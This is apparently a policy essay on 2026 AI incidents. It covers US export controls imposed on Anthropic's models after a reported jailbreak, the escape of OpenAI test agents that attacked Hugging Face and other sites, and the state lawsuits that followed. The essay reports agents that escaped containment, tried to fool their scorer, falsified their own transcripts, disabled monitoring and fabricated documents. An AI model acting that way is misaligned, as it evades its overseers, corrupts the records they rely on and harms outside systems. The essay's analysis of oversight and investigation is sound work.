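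The directive was a letter from the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick. It required Anthropic, "until further notice", to apply for "an individually-validated license" before exporting either model, according to Bloomberg's report on the text, which News Times carried as *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). The letter threatened criminal and civil penalties. It also covered "deemed exports", which means giving controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States, so Anthropic needed a licence even to let its own foreign employees use the models.

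The order's terms allowed Americans to keep their access, but it took effect immediately and Anthropic had no reliable way to verify users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for all customers. Its older models stayed available.

### Two accounts of the same Friday

Officials and people close to Anthropic disagree about much of what happened before the letter. Axios, Nolan's *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (2026), and Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* report both sides.

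| | Officials | Anthropic and people close to it |
|---|---|---|
| Before the launch | They made clear that this release would be the first test of a new executive order on AI | Anthropic told the government about the launch several times, and nobody objected |
| Time to respond | They spent hours asking the company to act | The warning came without notice and with a 90-minute deadline |
| Anthropic's response | Amodei refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model | The company never refused to fix anything |
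| Seriousness | The bypass opened up the full hacking abilities of Mythos | The bypass was narrow and turned up minor flaws that other models can also find |

Both sides may be telling the truth about whether Anthropic refused. Anthropic argued on the phone that the finding was minor and didn't show a flaw in its safety systems. An official who had asked for a fix could easily have taken that as a refusal, even if the company would have accepted a smaller change. The letter arrived almost three hours after the 90-minute deadline, so Anthropic had time to argue but hardly enough to build and test a new safeguard.

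Anthropic's complaint that it received no detailed written support is well founded. Lutnick's letter gave no basis for the restrictions, according to Bloomberg, which saw a copy. Anthropic said the government had offered only "verbal evidence" of a possible narrow jailbreak. Amazon had told Anthropic about the finding, and Anthropic had read a report that it believed was behind the order. But it still had to guess which claim it was answering and whether officials had other evidence.

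Officials were also annoyed that Anthropic hadn't waited for the executive order's review process, according to The Decoder's *The US government may be asking Anthropic the impossible*. President Trump had signed that order on 2 June, a week before the launch. It told agencies to set up a voluntary scheme for developers to share models with the government up to 30 days before release. The office that might have reviewed Fable 5 did not exist yet. Anthropic says the US government did help test the safeguards in the weeks before launch.

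Anthropic also argued that recalling a model over one narrow jailbreak would, if applied to every developer, stop all new releases of frontier models. This would be right if officials had meant the standard for every model, but one of them told Axios that other models on the market were below Mythos's level, so the government didn't see them as the same threat. A narrow jailbreak of a very capable model may deserve more attention than a broad jailbreak of a weak one. Officials still had to show that this jailbreak gave users access to the model's dangerous abilities.

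### Amazon's interests and the other callers

Amazon's researchers had seen the behaviour themselves and written it up, which is a better basis of knowledge than most insiders can offer. Their claim reached Bessent through Jassy, but officials also received a report of the work, so they didn't have to rely on Jassy's summary.

Amazon had large commercial interests both for and against a shutdown. Herrera and Nolan report that it had invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic. AI Central's *Investor and Informant* adds that Amazon hosts Anthropic's models under a $100 billion computing agreement and also sells competing models, none of which the order affected. A shutdown might therefore win Amazon some customers, but it would damage a much larger investment just as Anthropic prepared to sell shares to the public. Amazon also told Anthropic about the problem first, which would be a strange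 choice if it wanted to sabotage the company. These facts make it unlikely that Amazon invented the finding, but they don't show that the finding was serious.

Jassy may not have wanted a shutdown. He told Bessent that he was worried about the hacking abilities of all companies' frontier models. The AI Daily Brief relays a Wall Street Journal report that he may have intended a general warning, but the government responded with an order against one developer.

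It's also unclear whether Amazon volunteered the warning. A source told Politico that the government had asked Amazon for feedback on the model. Amazon would say only that governments often seek its advice on security risks.

At least five other companies called officials on Thursday evening and Friday morning, according to Axios. Fox Business reports that Amazon and the five others all found a workaround. Six separate breaks of the safeguards would have been strong corroboration, but neither outlet names the five or describes what they tested, and Anthropic understood that the government had received only one potential jailbreak. The callers may have only heard about Amazon's result, in which case all six reports rested on one finding. Some of them may also compete with Anthropic. An official could have checked by asking each caller whether its own staff had run the test, when they ran it,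 and what the output was.

Amazon does not seem to have suffered for reporting its finding. One of its engineers told Fortune that colleagues joked about the company having "snitched", and Anthropic has since invited Amazon to help write an industry standard on jailbreaks. An individual employee who took the same finding to the government could hardly count on being treated as well.

### What the government had checked before it acted

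Jeffrey Kessler runs the Bureau of Industry and Security, which handles export controls for the Commerce Department. S&P Global (2026) reported that when members of Congress questioned him in July about Jassy's reported warning, he replied that the order "wasn't based on a phone call" and rested on "our evaluation of the risks of the dissemination of the model". Asked whether his bureau had done its own analysis, he pointed to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests AI models for the department.

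Kessler did not say what CAISI had tested, or when. Its staff may have rerun Amazon's test on Friday morning. He may equally have meant the tests before launch, which could have shown how capable the model was but not whether Amazon's technique worked. No public evidence shows that anyone in government reproduced Amazon's result before Lutnick sent the letter. Kessler confirmed that other departments had not reviewed the order and said the law didn't require them to.

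Four members of Congress from both parties had already asked Lutnick for the missing evidence. In the Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Letter to Commerce Department on frontier model export controls* (2026), dated 18 June, they asked for the technical evaluations behind the order and the names of those who took part. They also asked whether other public models had the same capability, and whether Anthropic had received the facts and a chance to fix the problem.

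The government may have had other reasons to act. Semafor reported that officials suspected a China-linked group had already used the jailbreak, though it was unclear what evidence they had. Actual misuse by a foreign group would have justified an emergency order much better than a laboratory finding. But Anthropic says the White House never raised the subject with it.

According to the Washington Post, as relayed by Herrera and Nolan, the National Security Agency was pushing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out and before Amazon tested anything. Anthropic had added about 50 organisations to a government-approved Glasswing list, and officials suspected one of them, a South Korean telecoms company, of ties to China. A source close to Anthropic said Anthropic quickly cut the company off when asked. Relations with the government were also poor because the Pentagon had labelled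 Anthropic a "supply chain risk" earlier in the year, after the two sides failed to agree on military uses of its models. David Sacks, a White House adviser, denied that this dispute had anything to do with the order.

If the Post is right, Amazon's report may have been partly an occasion for officials to do what they already wanted. The report could still be accurate, but people who already favour a measure have less reason to look hard for weaknesses in the evidence for it.

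### What later tests found

Anthropic spent the following two weeks reviewing Amazon's evidence with Amazon and the government. Fable 5 had found software vulnerabilities and written code showing how an attacker could exploit one of them. Anthropic then gave the same tasks to other models. Several less capable ones found the same vulnerabilities, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. All eight models that Anthropic lists could also produce the exploit demonstration, including Claude Haiku 4.5, one of the company's weaker models.

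If these results are right, the technique was real but gave attackers only what other models already offered. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this result, and it chose the models and ran the tests. But anyone with Amazon's test files could easily check the claim by repeating the comparison.

In its first statement, on 12 June, Anthropic had described the finding as a small number of minor, previously known vulnerabilities and didn't mention the exploit code. According to The AI Daily Brief's summary of the Wall Street Journal's reporting, the researchers failed to get working exploit code. Anthropic didn't say in its later account how well the code worked, so the two accounts may be compatible. Still, an official who relied only on the first statement wouldn't have known about the exploit code, the most worrying part of the result.

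Katie Moussouris, founder of the security company Luta Security, believes she is the only outside expert to have read Amazon's report. She writes in the company's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense* that the researchers used software with known flaws and new code in which they had planted flaws. They had therefore not shown Fable 5 discovering an unknown weakness in a real system. In her view, the model was doing ordinary defensive work that developers couldn't block without making it worse at repairing software.

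Moussouris is well qualified and sits on a technical advisory committee of the Commerce Department. But Anthropic chose her and gave her Amazon's report, and she had a strong view on export controls from years of negotiating over them. She has said that Anthropic isn't paying her, according to a passage from The Atlantic that Willison (2026) quotes. CyberScoop reported that dozens of other security experts signed an open letter against the order, arguing that models like Mythos are "not uniquely good" at this work. Moussouris acknowledges that her colleagues hadn't read the report, so their letter can't corroborate her reading of it. The letter is still useful evidence about how the models compare in daily use.

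### How the models came back

Talks in Washington had stalled by 16 June. According to press accounts, officials wanted safeguards that nobody could bypass, which many experts consider impossible with current technology. The government eventually accepted a much less demanding standard.

On 26 June, Lutnick allowed a list of approved organisations to use Mythos 5 again. He wrote in his letter that talks with Anthropic had "yielded significant progress", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). The government lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, 18 days after imposing them, and Fable 5 became publicly available again the next day.

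By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier, which it says blocks Amazon's technique more than 99 per cent of the time. The classifier also blocks more harmless requests from programmers. Anthropic promised the government earlier access to its most capable models and their safeguards, quick notice of significant jailbreaks, and staff and computing power for joint research. It reported that CAISI had tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". If CAISI held that view of the old safeguards on 12 June, it's hard to see why they warranted an emergency order, but CAISI may have reached that view only afterwards.

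Lutnick said his department had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve Fable 5", according to Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. No statute had required Anthropic to get approval before the launch. *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) called the outcome a fragile truce.

### What a short check could have settled

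Over a weekend, CAISI could have asked Amazon's researchers for their exact inputs and outputs and rerun the test on Fable 5. This would have shown whether the bypass worked reliably or only after many attempts.

CAISI could then have given the same tasks to older models. The result would matter to the case for a halt, because removing one model protects nobody if a dozen models already on sale can do the same thing. Anthropic said on the evening of the order that it had already confirmed that GPT-5.5 and other models had the same level of capability. According to Moussouris, Amazon had included Opus, a less capable Anthropic model, in its own tests, so officials may already have had part of the comparison.

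A comparison on easy tasks would not have answered the officials' best argument, though, which was their fear of what else the technique might unlock in a model with Mythos 5's abilities. CAISI would have needed to try the technique on hard tasks that Mythos 5 can do and weaker models can't. If Fable 5 had refused or failed those tasks, the bypass would have looked as narrow as Anthropic claimed. If it had succeeded, the government would have had a much stronger case for keeping it offline.

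Officials could also have looked for evidence of misuse. Anthropic keeps Fable 5 customers' data for 30 days to investigate jailbreaks. The model had been public for less than four days, so the records should have covered its whole release. Searching them for Amazon's technique might have shown whether anyone else was using it, including the group that officials reportedly suspected. A preservation order would have prevented the records from being deleted in the meantime.

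Even good results would have left some risk. *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, notes that the UK's AI Security Institute had found a jailbreak for single exchanges with Fable 5 within hours and extended it to longer automated tasks within days. But the possibility that a narrow finding can broaden this quickly is a reason to keep testing and monitoring the model, and it applies to every model with similar abilities.

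CNAS recommends a permanent government process that would reproduce each reported jailbreak, test it on models from several companies, and judge its severity before choosing a response. On CNAS's scale, severity depends on how many kinds of request the jailbreak works on, whether it works in long automated tasks, how dangerous the result is, and how many people could use it. Anthropic is drafting a similar scale with Amazon, Microsoft and Google. A shared scale would help, but these companies all sell AI models, or access to them, and would benefit from a lenient scale. A regulator could use their scale but score jailbreaks itself.

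### Narrower orders

Commerce could have left Mythos 5 out of the order. Amazon's finding concerned the safeguards on Fable 5, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards by design and went only to selected organisations. If officials distrusted some of those organisations, they could have asked Anthropic to remove them, as they had with the telecoms company. Instead, companies using Mythos 5 to repair important software lost access for two weeks, which may itself have created security risks.

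*Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026) reports that the June 26 letter exempted the approved organisations, their foreign employees and Anthropic's own foreign employees. A narrower order might have included the same exemptions from the start. Officials may have wanted assurances before granting them, but they could have sought those assurances while vetted users kept working.

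The easiest temporary measure would probably have been a stricter filter. When Fable 5's classifiers block a request, it goes to Opus 4.8, a less capable model. Anthropic could have sent anything resembling security work to Opus 4.8 for a few days while CAISI ran its tests. Programmers would have lost some legitimate help, and a filter adjusted in a hurry might have missed some versions of the technique. But Fable 5's other users, including the British hospitals and researchers that one member of Parliament mentioned, could have kept using it.

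A full suspension would have been reasonable if the filter had failed or if CAISI had found that the technique unlocked Mythos-level abilities. Solid evidence that a hostile group was using the jailbreak would also have justified an immediate suspension. On the evidence now public, a short restriction on Fable 5 seems defensible, but an open-ended ban on both models does not.

### Export controls as an emergency brake

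The Commerce Department used export controls because they were quick. Its letter was an "is informed" notice, which lets the department privately tell a single company that it needs a licence, without a hearing first. According to Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, the department relied partly on a rule about military-intelligence uses in certain countries, including Russia and China. But the letter covered foreign nationals from every country and didn't specify which military-intelligence use it was meant to prevent.

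A nationality rule is also poorly suited to preventing misuse of a jailbreak. An American criminal can misuse one as easily as a foreign spy can, but the letter, taken literally, would have let the American keep using the model while cutting off a hospital in London. The order stopped everyone only because Anthropic couldn't distinguish its users by nationality. Before issuing an emergency order, an agency needs to ask how the developer will comply, because the order may affect many more people than its wording covers.

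The legal basis was doubtful too. The Harvard Law Review essay argues that people who use a model online never receive its weights or code, and that Commerce has traditionally treated cloud computing as a service outside these rules. The department could reply that foreign companies can copy some of a model's abilities by training their own models on its answers. Charlie Bullock of LawAI told Fortune that the letter was "on very shaky legal ground". A company challenged the order in court on 23 June, a week before the controls ended.

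Anthropic accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a fair, transparent process set out in law, and Amodei later asked for a federal power to halt development. The June letter set no test for the strength of the evidence and no conditions for ending the ban. California's November proposal covers both.

Kessler told Congress that companies now know his bureau has "tools at our disposal" if they ignore the voluntary process. This may persuade developers to submit their models for testing before release, but Ben Murphy of the Institute for Progress, a think tank, warned that the order might discourage AI companies from being open with the government about their models. A company that expects one test result to cause a worldwide shutdown the next day has a reason to share such results with as few people as possible. Regulators would then depend even more on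 insiders to report them.

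## The Hugging Face break-in and the state cases against OpenAI

In July 2026, OpenAI was measuring how well two of its models could hack. It ran copies of them as agents, each working through a task on its own, in an environment that should have kept them off the internet. A large group of the agents got out and broke into Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July. Florida later told a court that Hugging Face's employees watched the attack happen but couldn't stop it, according to WPTV's *Florida Attorney General seeks emergency order to restrict ChatGPT* (2026). Hugging Face disclosed the breach on 16 July, three days before OpenAI spotted suspicious activity in its own systems. On 20 July OpenAI concluded that its agents were probably responsible and told Hugging Face. It told the public the next day.

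Two states later used the break-in against OpenAI in court. In September, Florida asked a judge to stop the company from developing new models without outside approval, and quoted several insiders in support. California sued in November after an investigation. Both states had unusually good records because OpenAI had published a technical report and let outside researchers examine what its agents had done.

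### Warnings inside OpenAI

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) points out that OpenAI's staff had seen signs of trouble for weeks. In late May, according to OpenAI's report, an internal team noticed an agent using an improvised message board and getting onto the internet without permission. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alarm. Staff traced it to a hacking test in which agents were using the message board, and the on-call team advised that the test didn't need to stop.

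On 5 July, after an internal system crashed, responders discovered that agents had gained administrator-level control of it. OpenAI took the system offline, kept its data and made repairs, then restarted its hacking tests on 7 July. The incident response leaders did not yet know about the message board or understand why it mattered. OpenAI accepts that, with hindsight, some of these signals could have prompted an earlier response.

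Someone who had worked on the 5 July response could have given a regulator an excellent report. They had seen the incident themselves and could give its date, and OpenAI still had the data to check their account. The regulator could have asked OpenAI to delay the restart until an outsider had looked at the repairs, and the company would have lost a few days of testing. But the employee would first have had to realise that a crashed server was a matter for a regulator, when the company's leaders had missed its significance.

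Insiders could not have reported some other incidents because OpenAI itself had not noticed them, even if the evidence was in its logs. In May, OpenAI's agents also attacked RubyGems, an online service for software developers. Nobody, including OpenAI, had worked out that its agents were responsible until researchers revealed it on 11 September. Florida puts the delay at five months, although May to 11 September is closer to four.

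### What METR and Redwood Research could see

*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes six days of work inside OpenAI. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work for METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, and Ryan Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how to keep AI systems under control.

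OpenAI planned one visit, from the evening of 29 July to the evening of 31 July. It invited the researchers back on 5 and 6 August, after they questioned in their first report how OpenAI had put the data together. They returned on 15 and 16 August because they had pointed out in their second report that the data was incomplete. By the end they had more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had posted, and about 1,300 transcripts, each recording one agent's actions and reasoning. OpenAI's staff also answered questions and collected data at their request. The researchers took no payment, though they accepted free credits for running AI models and used about $400,000 worth.

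They found that about 1,200 agents had used the message board and about 700 of these joined the attack. The agents seem to have been trying mainly to learn how their test's automated scorer worked so that they could fool it. Some recognised that attacking Hugging Face fell outside their task but joined in anyway.

The researchers established all this from records of the agents' words and actions. They depended on OpenAI for those records, and they acknowledge that a small fraction of the activity is missing. Because there was far too much for three people to read, they had to delegate much of the analysis to AI agents, which they describe as "often-unreliable".

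Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI asked the researchers to look only at 7 to 13 July. The researchers give the official starting date as 26 June, but the discrepancy makes little practical difference because almost every transcript they reviewed dates from 7 July or later. Their investigation did not cover the events of May or a later attack in which, according to Axios, agents gained administrator-level access to part of OpenAI's own cloud systems. It also did not cover how OpenAI had investigated the incident or how it planned to prevent another. The researchers did not see OpenAI's report before publication and did not check its claims.

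A regulator deciding whether to trust OpenAI to contain its models would want to know about these subjects. The available account of the 27 June decision to let the test continue, for example, is OpenAI's own. The decision embarrasses the company, which is a good reason to believe the account, but outsiders can't tell whether staff made other decisions like it.

OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from the researchers' report. It allowed them 30 direct quotations from the agents' reasoning, compared with more than 100 in the private version. Wijk and colleagues say that, except where they note it, OpenAI removed nothing else important to their conclusions. They stand by their findings, but admit they worried that the report might discourage other companies from inviting investigators in, and that this affected some of their drafting and redaction decisions.

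A reader commenting on the version of *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning* posted to the discussion forum LessWrong called OpenAI's terms "extremely restrictive". The reader wanted investigators to have the same access and editorial independence as the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates plane crashes in the United States, with a law to compel companies if necessary.

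The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR also wants broader investigations, in which outside researchers would find out whether particular training runs caused the misbehaviour and whether the developer's planned fixes would work. METR acknowledges that this could take weeks or months, and suggests that a narrower first investigation could establish the basic facts sooner. A regulator could likewise order a short halt based on the basic facts and decide on a longer one once it understands the cause. These investigations also depend on cooperation from people inside the company, and in October OpenAI dismissed its contact for METR.

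### Logs that people misread and agents altered

Even with this much access, the researchers at first misunderstood part of the evidence. They thought "PHASEONE", a term in the agents' messages, meant a stage in a project. On their third visit they learned that it was the name of an agent, usually one that had organised much of the work. An engineer who sends a regulator a worrying log could easily make a similar mistake, and a regulator with only a weekend to decide might not catch it.

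The agents had also tried to tamper with the records. They looked for ways to edit or delete their own transcripts because they wrongly believed that the scorer would check them for signs of cheating. In about 7 per cent of the transcripts the researchers evaluated, an agent had managed in some places to make it look as if it had run a different command. All the falsified passages the researchers saw were small, so their main findings probably still hold.

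At Theranos, an inspector could compare a former employee's account with the blood-testing machine's own records. That method worked well there, but it is weaker for AI agents, which may change their logs to mislead an inspector. An AI regulator needs at least one set of logs that the agents had no means of changing, and a preservation order should cover those logs as well as the transcripts.

### Australia's wait

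Another of OpenAI's agents got into an Australian government website in June 2026. *Stop calling it safe* (Stan, 2026) identifies the site as the statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. In its motion, Florida says the site contains private healthcare information, which makes the breach sound more serious than access to a statistics site would normally be.

According to the motion, OpenAI learned of the breach in August and told the Australian government on 10 September. The company sent the notice to a routine inbox for disclosures without alerting senior officials. Australia's prime minister announced the breach on 23 September and said OpenAI had taken "way too long".

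These dates allow a rough measurement of each delay:

| Period | Length |
|---|---|
| From the breach to OpenAI's discovery | 32 to 91 days |
| From OpenAI's discovery to its notice to Australia | 10 to 40 days |
| From the notice to the public announcement | 13 days |

The ranges are wide because the motion gives only the months of the breach and its discovery. During the second period, OpenAI knew about the breach and the Australian government didn't, so an employee's report could have warned the government between ten days and almost six weeks earlier. California's 15-day deadline for reporting critical safety incidents probably would not have applied, since nobody is known to have been hurt. If it had, OpenAI would have met it only by discovering the breach on or after 26 August.

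How OpenAI gave notice matters as well as when. A message sent to a routine inbox can easily get lost, as the first warning about Abbott's factory did at the FDA. A law on reporting incidents should therefore name an office that must receive and acknowledge reports.

### Florida's request for a halt

Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, sued OpenAI and Altman in June, before the break-in. His case is mostly about consumer protection. He accuses OpenAI of marketing ChatGPT to the public, including children, while hiding its dangers and "suppressing internal safety warnings", according to WLRN's *Florida AG files to block ChatGPT development and place restrictions on OpenAI*.

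OpenAI moved Florida's case to federal court on 2 July, arguing that one of the ten counts depended on a federal children's privacy law, according to *Florida seeks court ruling to officially classify Sam Altman and ChatGPT* (Tom's Hardware). Florida called the move "preposterous" and accused the company of seeking delay. On 10 September, Mealey's reported in *Judge Sends Florida’s Suit Against OpenAI Back To State Court* (2026) that a federal judge had sent the case back to state court.

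On 28 September Uthmeier asked the state court in Highlands County for a temporary injunction that would bind OpenAI until the trial ended. It would stop the company from developing new AI models without independent safeguards and third-party approval. It would also keep minors in Florida off ChatGPT, restrict the collection of children's data, and stop OpenAI from marketing the chatbot as safe or giving it human-like traits such as first-person speech. The request about new models would restrict research at a company based in San Francisco, while the others concern a product that people in Florida already use.

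Uthmeier argues that the state doesn't have to prove that irreparable harm would follow without the order, because Florida's law on deceptive and unfair trade practices expressly allows injunctions. He says the state needs to show only that it will probably win its case. If he is right, a judge could halt the development of new models without deciding how likely a catastrophe is.

That would be a strange test for an emergency order, because whether a company has misled parents about a chatbot doesn't show whether it is about to lose control of its next model. Uthmeier's legal standard fits his requests about marketing and children much better than his request about new models, which depends on a prediction of danger.

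### Sorting Florida's evidence

Uthmeier relied on several kinds of evidence:

| Evidence | Basis of knowledge | Type |
|---|---|---|
| Jacob Coxon's resignation statement | He had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic | Opinion |
| Paul Christiano's warning | He sits on OpenAI's board | Opinion |
| Calls for caution from Altman and Jakub Pachocki | They lead the company and its research | Opinion from the company's own leaders |
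| OpenAI's reports on its agents | The company's own records | Admission |
| The Hugging Face break-in | Hugging Face saw it, and OpenAI's records show who did it | First-hand, admitted and corroborated |
| The Australian breach | OpenAI discovered it and told Australia | Admission, later announced by the victim |
| The RubyGems attack | Researchers traced it | Documented incident |
| A press report of tens of thousands of incidents under investigation | Journalists' sources | Second-hand |

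Coxon announced on X on 8 September that he was resigning from Anthropic. He wrote that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly and that they were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". The passages quoted in press accounts of the motion contain no date, test result or document that a judge could check. Coxon was leaving Anthropic, so what he knew about OpenAI in September probably came from his earlier job at OpenAI, from people he knew or from public reports. In WPTV's slightly differently worded account of the motion, he accuses only OpenAI. A judge would need to read the original post to see that he was criticising both companies.

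Uthmeier also quotes a former OpenAI employee, now at Anthropic, who replied to Coxon that AI had a more than 10 per cent chance of killing all humans within a decade. The estimate seems sincere, but a court can't test it, and the man works for a competitor.

Christiano's warning deserves more weight. He is a well-known researcher on alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to do what people intend, and was the newest member of OpenAI's board. He wrote that he saw a "meaningful risk" of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control "in the very near term". He also wrote that OpenAI was not "currently on track" to make that risk acceptably small.

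The first part is a prediction that Christiano based on the recent progress of AI and the continuing difficulty of alignment, both of which outsiders can assess. His judgement of OpenAI may rest on things only a director would see, such as its safety plans or internal test results. He also had little to gain by criticising a company he helps to govern. But in the passage Uthmeier quotes, Christiano doesn't say what he saw.

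Florida could argue that a director's words count as an admission by OpenAI. OpenAI could reply that Christiano wrote "I" and was not speaking for the board. Calling him as a witness would be more useful than settling this point. A lawyer could ask which plans he had read, what he thought was missing from them and what would change his mind. His answers might turn his opinion into claims that somebody could check against documents.

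Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, had written on 6 September that the moment called for "extreme caution" and that he feared nobody was prepared for machine intelligence to keep rising rapidly. The agreement between him, Coxon, Christiano and the Anthropic employee shows that the worry is common among people who know the technology well. It is much weaker evidence than four independent observations of the same event, because all four had seen much of the same public evidence and had probably read one another's arguments.

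The June lawsuit used a different kind of insider evidence. According to Tom's Hardware, it relied partly on Greg Brockman's diary and on Tasha McCauley's testimony about a "toxic culture of lying", both of which came out at the trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit. McCauley's testimony bears on whether OpenAI's assurances can be trusted, but she left the board in 2023 and couldn't say how well the company was containing its agents in 2026.

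### OpenAI's admissions

Uthmeier's best evidence came from OpenAI. On 16 September the company disclosed six more incidents in which its models had got round their restrictions. By 25 September the number had risen to several dozen incidents, including attempts to break into the US Department of Commerce and the Securities and Exchange Commission. In one incident, agents posted 53 images from ChatGPT users online. In another, an agent wrote documents and uploaded them so that it could appear to have found them on the internet.

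A company has little reason to invent facts like these, so a court can be fairly confident that they happened. But OpenAI decides which incidents to look for, when to disclose them and how to describe them. The number rose from six to several dozen within nine days, which suggests any early count would have been far too low.

Some of the admissions prove less than Uthmeier wants. He cites messages in which agents told one another that they felt "no obligation to be subservient to users". OpenAI's records can show that an agent wrote this, but a model can produce dramatic text without acting on it, and what the agents did to Hugging Face is much better evidence of danger. He also says OpenAI admits offering a service "without fully knowing how it works". Every developer of large AI models could truthfully say the same, so the admission does little to justify an order against one of them.

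His account of the Hugging Face attack differs from the technical reports in places. He says the activity went undetected for weeks before the first crash, but OpenAI's staff had noticed some of it and let it continue, which is arguably worse for the company. He also says the agents deceived the humans who oversaw them. Wijk and colleagues found that the agents were mostly trying to fool an automated scorer, although falsified transcripts would mislead human readers too. The central facts still hold, but an official acting on the motion alone would partly misunderstand what went wrong.

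Uthmeier also used Altman's public statements to argue that OpenAI already supported a halt. Five days before the motion, Altman had warned the United Nations Security Council that large benefits did not justify AI companies taking "too much technological risk". He had agreed that companies shouldn't train models unless they could make a very strong case that humans would keep control. According to Engadget's *Florida AG requests emergency order to stop OpenAI model development*, Uthmeier described his motion as "a rare request for an injunction where the Defendants themselves have publicly endorsed it" and wrote that the defendants had asked the government "to tie them to the mast".

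This is good rhetoric but a weak argument. Altman had endorsed a standard for the whole industry, and a company can want a rule that binds everyone without wanting an order that stops it alone. His statement would be more useful as a standard to hold him to. A judge could ask OpenAI to produce the "extremely strong case" for the next model it planned to train, and have an outside expert examine that case.

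### OpenAI's pause and a narrower order

On 25 September, three days before Uthmeier filed the motion, OpenAI announced that it had paused training of its most capable models. It said it would resume only when it was confident that additional safeguards were in place. Its spokesman, Drew Pusateri, cited the pause in his reply to Florida and said OpenAI wanted to work with states on policies for the entire industry, "not just one company".

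The pause made the request less urgent because training had already stopped. But OpenAI could still decide for itself when the new safeguards were good enough. The court could have ordered the company to keep its promise and to show the safeguards to an independent expert before restarting. That order would have burdened OpenAI little during the pause and given the court time to test the evidence.

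Such an order would also fit the evidence. Between May and September, OpenAI repeatedly failed to keep its agents inside the boundaries it had set, and sometimes took weeks or months to find out. These failures are a strong reason to check the company's test environments, require prompt notice to victims and protect its logs, but a weaker reason to control all development of new models, including models with no unusual ability to hack. The request, as WPTV describes it, also doesn't specify who would approve a new model or what test the model would have to pass.

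The judge had not yet decided whether to grant the injunction when FOX 13's *Florida attorney general asks judge to halt new OpenAI model development* covered the filing. A month later, Hindustan Times' *How Florida Took the Lead in Battling Big Tech* described the request without mentioning a decision, so the court had probably not ruled by late October. Altman has also reserved the right to argue that Florida's courts have no jurisdiction over him personally. A fast-moving danger from a new model could be over within a month, though that may be quick for a court.

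### California's investigation and lawsuit

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, took longer and collected evidence first. He opened a formal investigation into the Hugging Face attack and subpoenaed OpenAI in September, according to the Los Angeles Times article *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public*. He sued in San Francisco on 16 November, almost four months after OpenAI admitted its part in the attack.

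Bonta alleges that OpenAI knowingly developed and tested dangerous models without adequate safeguards, and misled the public about its safety and security. He calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" because the company chose to use a flawed environment to test models it knew were dangerous. OpenAI's own report supports his case, since it shows that the company knew by 5 July that agents in a hacking test had taken control of one of its systems, and that it restarted such tests two days later. OpenAI can answer that it had fixed the weaknesses it knew about and that the agents escaped through a new one. A court would then have to decide whether the company should have expected more weaknesses.

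Bonta asks the court to declare OpenAI a public nuisance, order it to change its practices and take away any profits it made from those he considers risky, according to the Associated Press's *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). Pusateri replied that every major AI company faces the same problem and that OpenAI had published detailed reports and strengthened its safeguards since the attack.

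Press accounts of the suit describe evidence that comes mainly from OpenAI's disclosures, and they mention no insider report. Bonta notes, for example, OpenAI's report in early October that agents it was using internally had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring. This is more relevant to the danger of future models than anything in Coxon's statement, because it describes an event that records can confirm.

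Bonta also claims that the attack resulted from "an internal culture at OpenAI that prioritizes growth and rapid model development over safety". This is harder to prove from published reports. A company's technical account may show that staff let a test run on, but only the people involved, or their messages, can show whether they were worried about a deadline or misjudged the alarm. The subpoena could help if OpenAI hands over those messages. Bonta's office says the company hasn't answered its "detailed questions" about other incidents, while Pusateri says OpenAI has cooperated constructively.

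In November four nonprofit groups also sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX under the same California unfair competition law that Bonta used. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* avoids the objection about singling out one company. Like Uthmeier, the groups rely heavily on what AI executives have said about the dangers of their own work, including Altman's 2015 remark about AI leading to the end of the world. That remark can't show what a model will do in 2026. The groups have better evidence in their list of recent incidents. Some of these involve OpenAI's rivals, such as a false report that one of Anthropic's models sent to the Philadelphia police.

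When Bonta announced his lawsuit, his office invited anyone with relevant information to come forward. OpenAI's employees could tell him who advised against stopping the test on 27 June, whether anyone objected to the restart on 7 July, and what managers said in reply. They would be describing events they had taken part in, and his office could check their accounts against the messages, which OpenAI should still have.

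## OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers and the protection of reporters

OpenAI employees had a recent reason to hesitate before accepting California's invitation to come forward. About six weeks earlier, on 1 October 2026, OpenAI had dismissed the safety researchers Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. The company accused them of mishandling sensitive information. They deny it, and believe OpenAI punished them for speaking out about safety or for working with outside researchers. The public evidence doesn't show who is right, but it is enough to work out how far California law protects an employee who does what these three say they did.

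### From a leak inquiry to three dismissals

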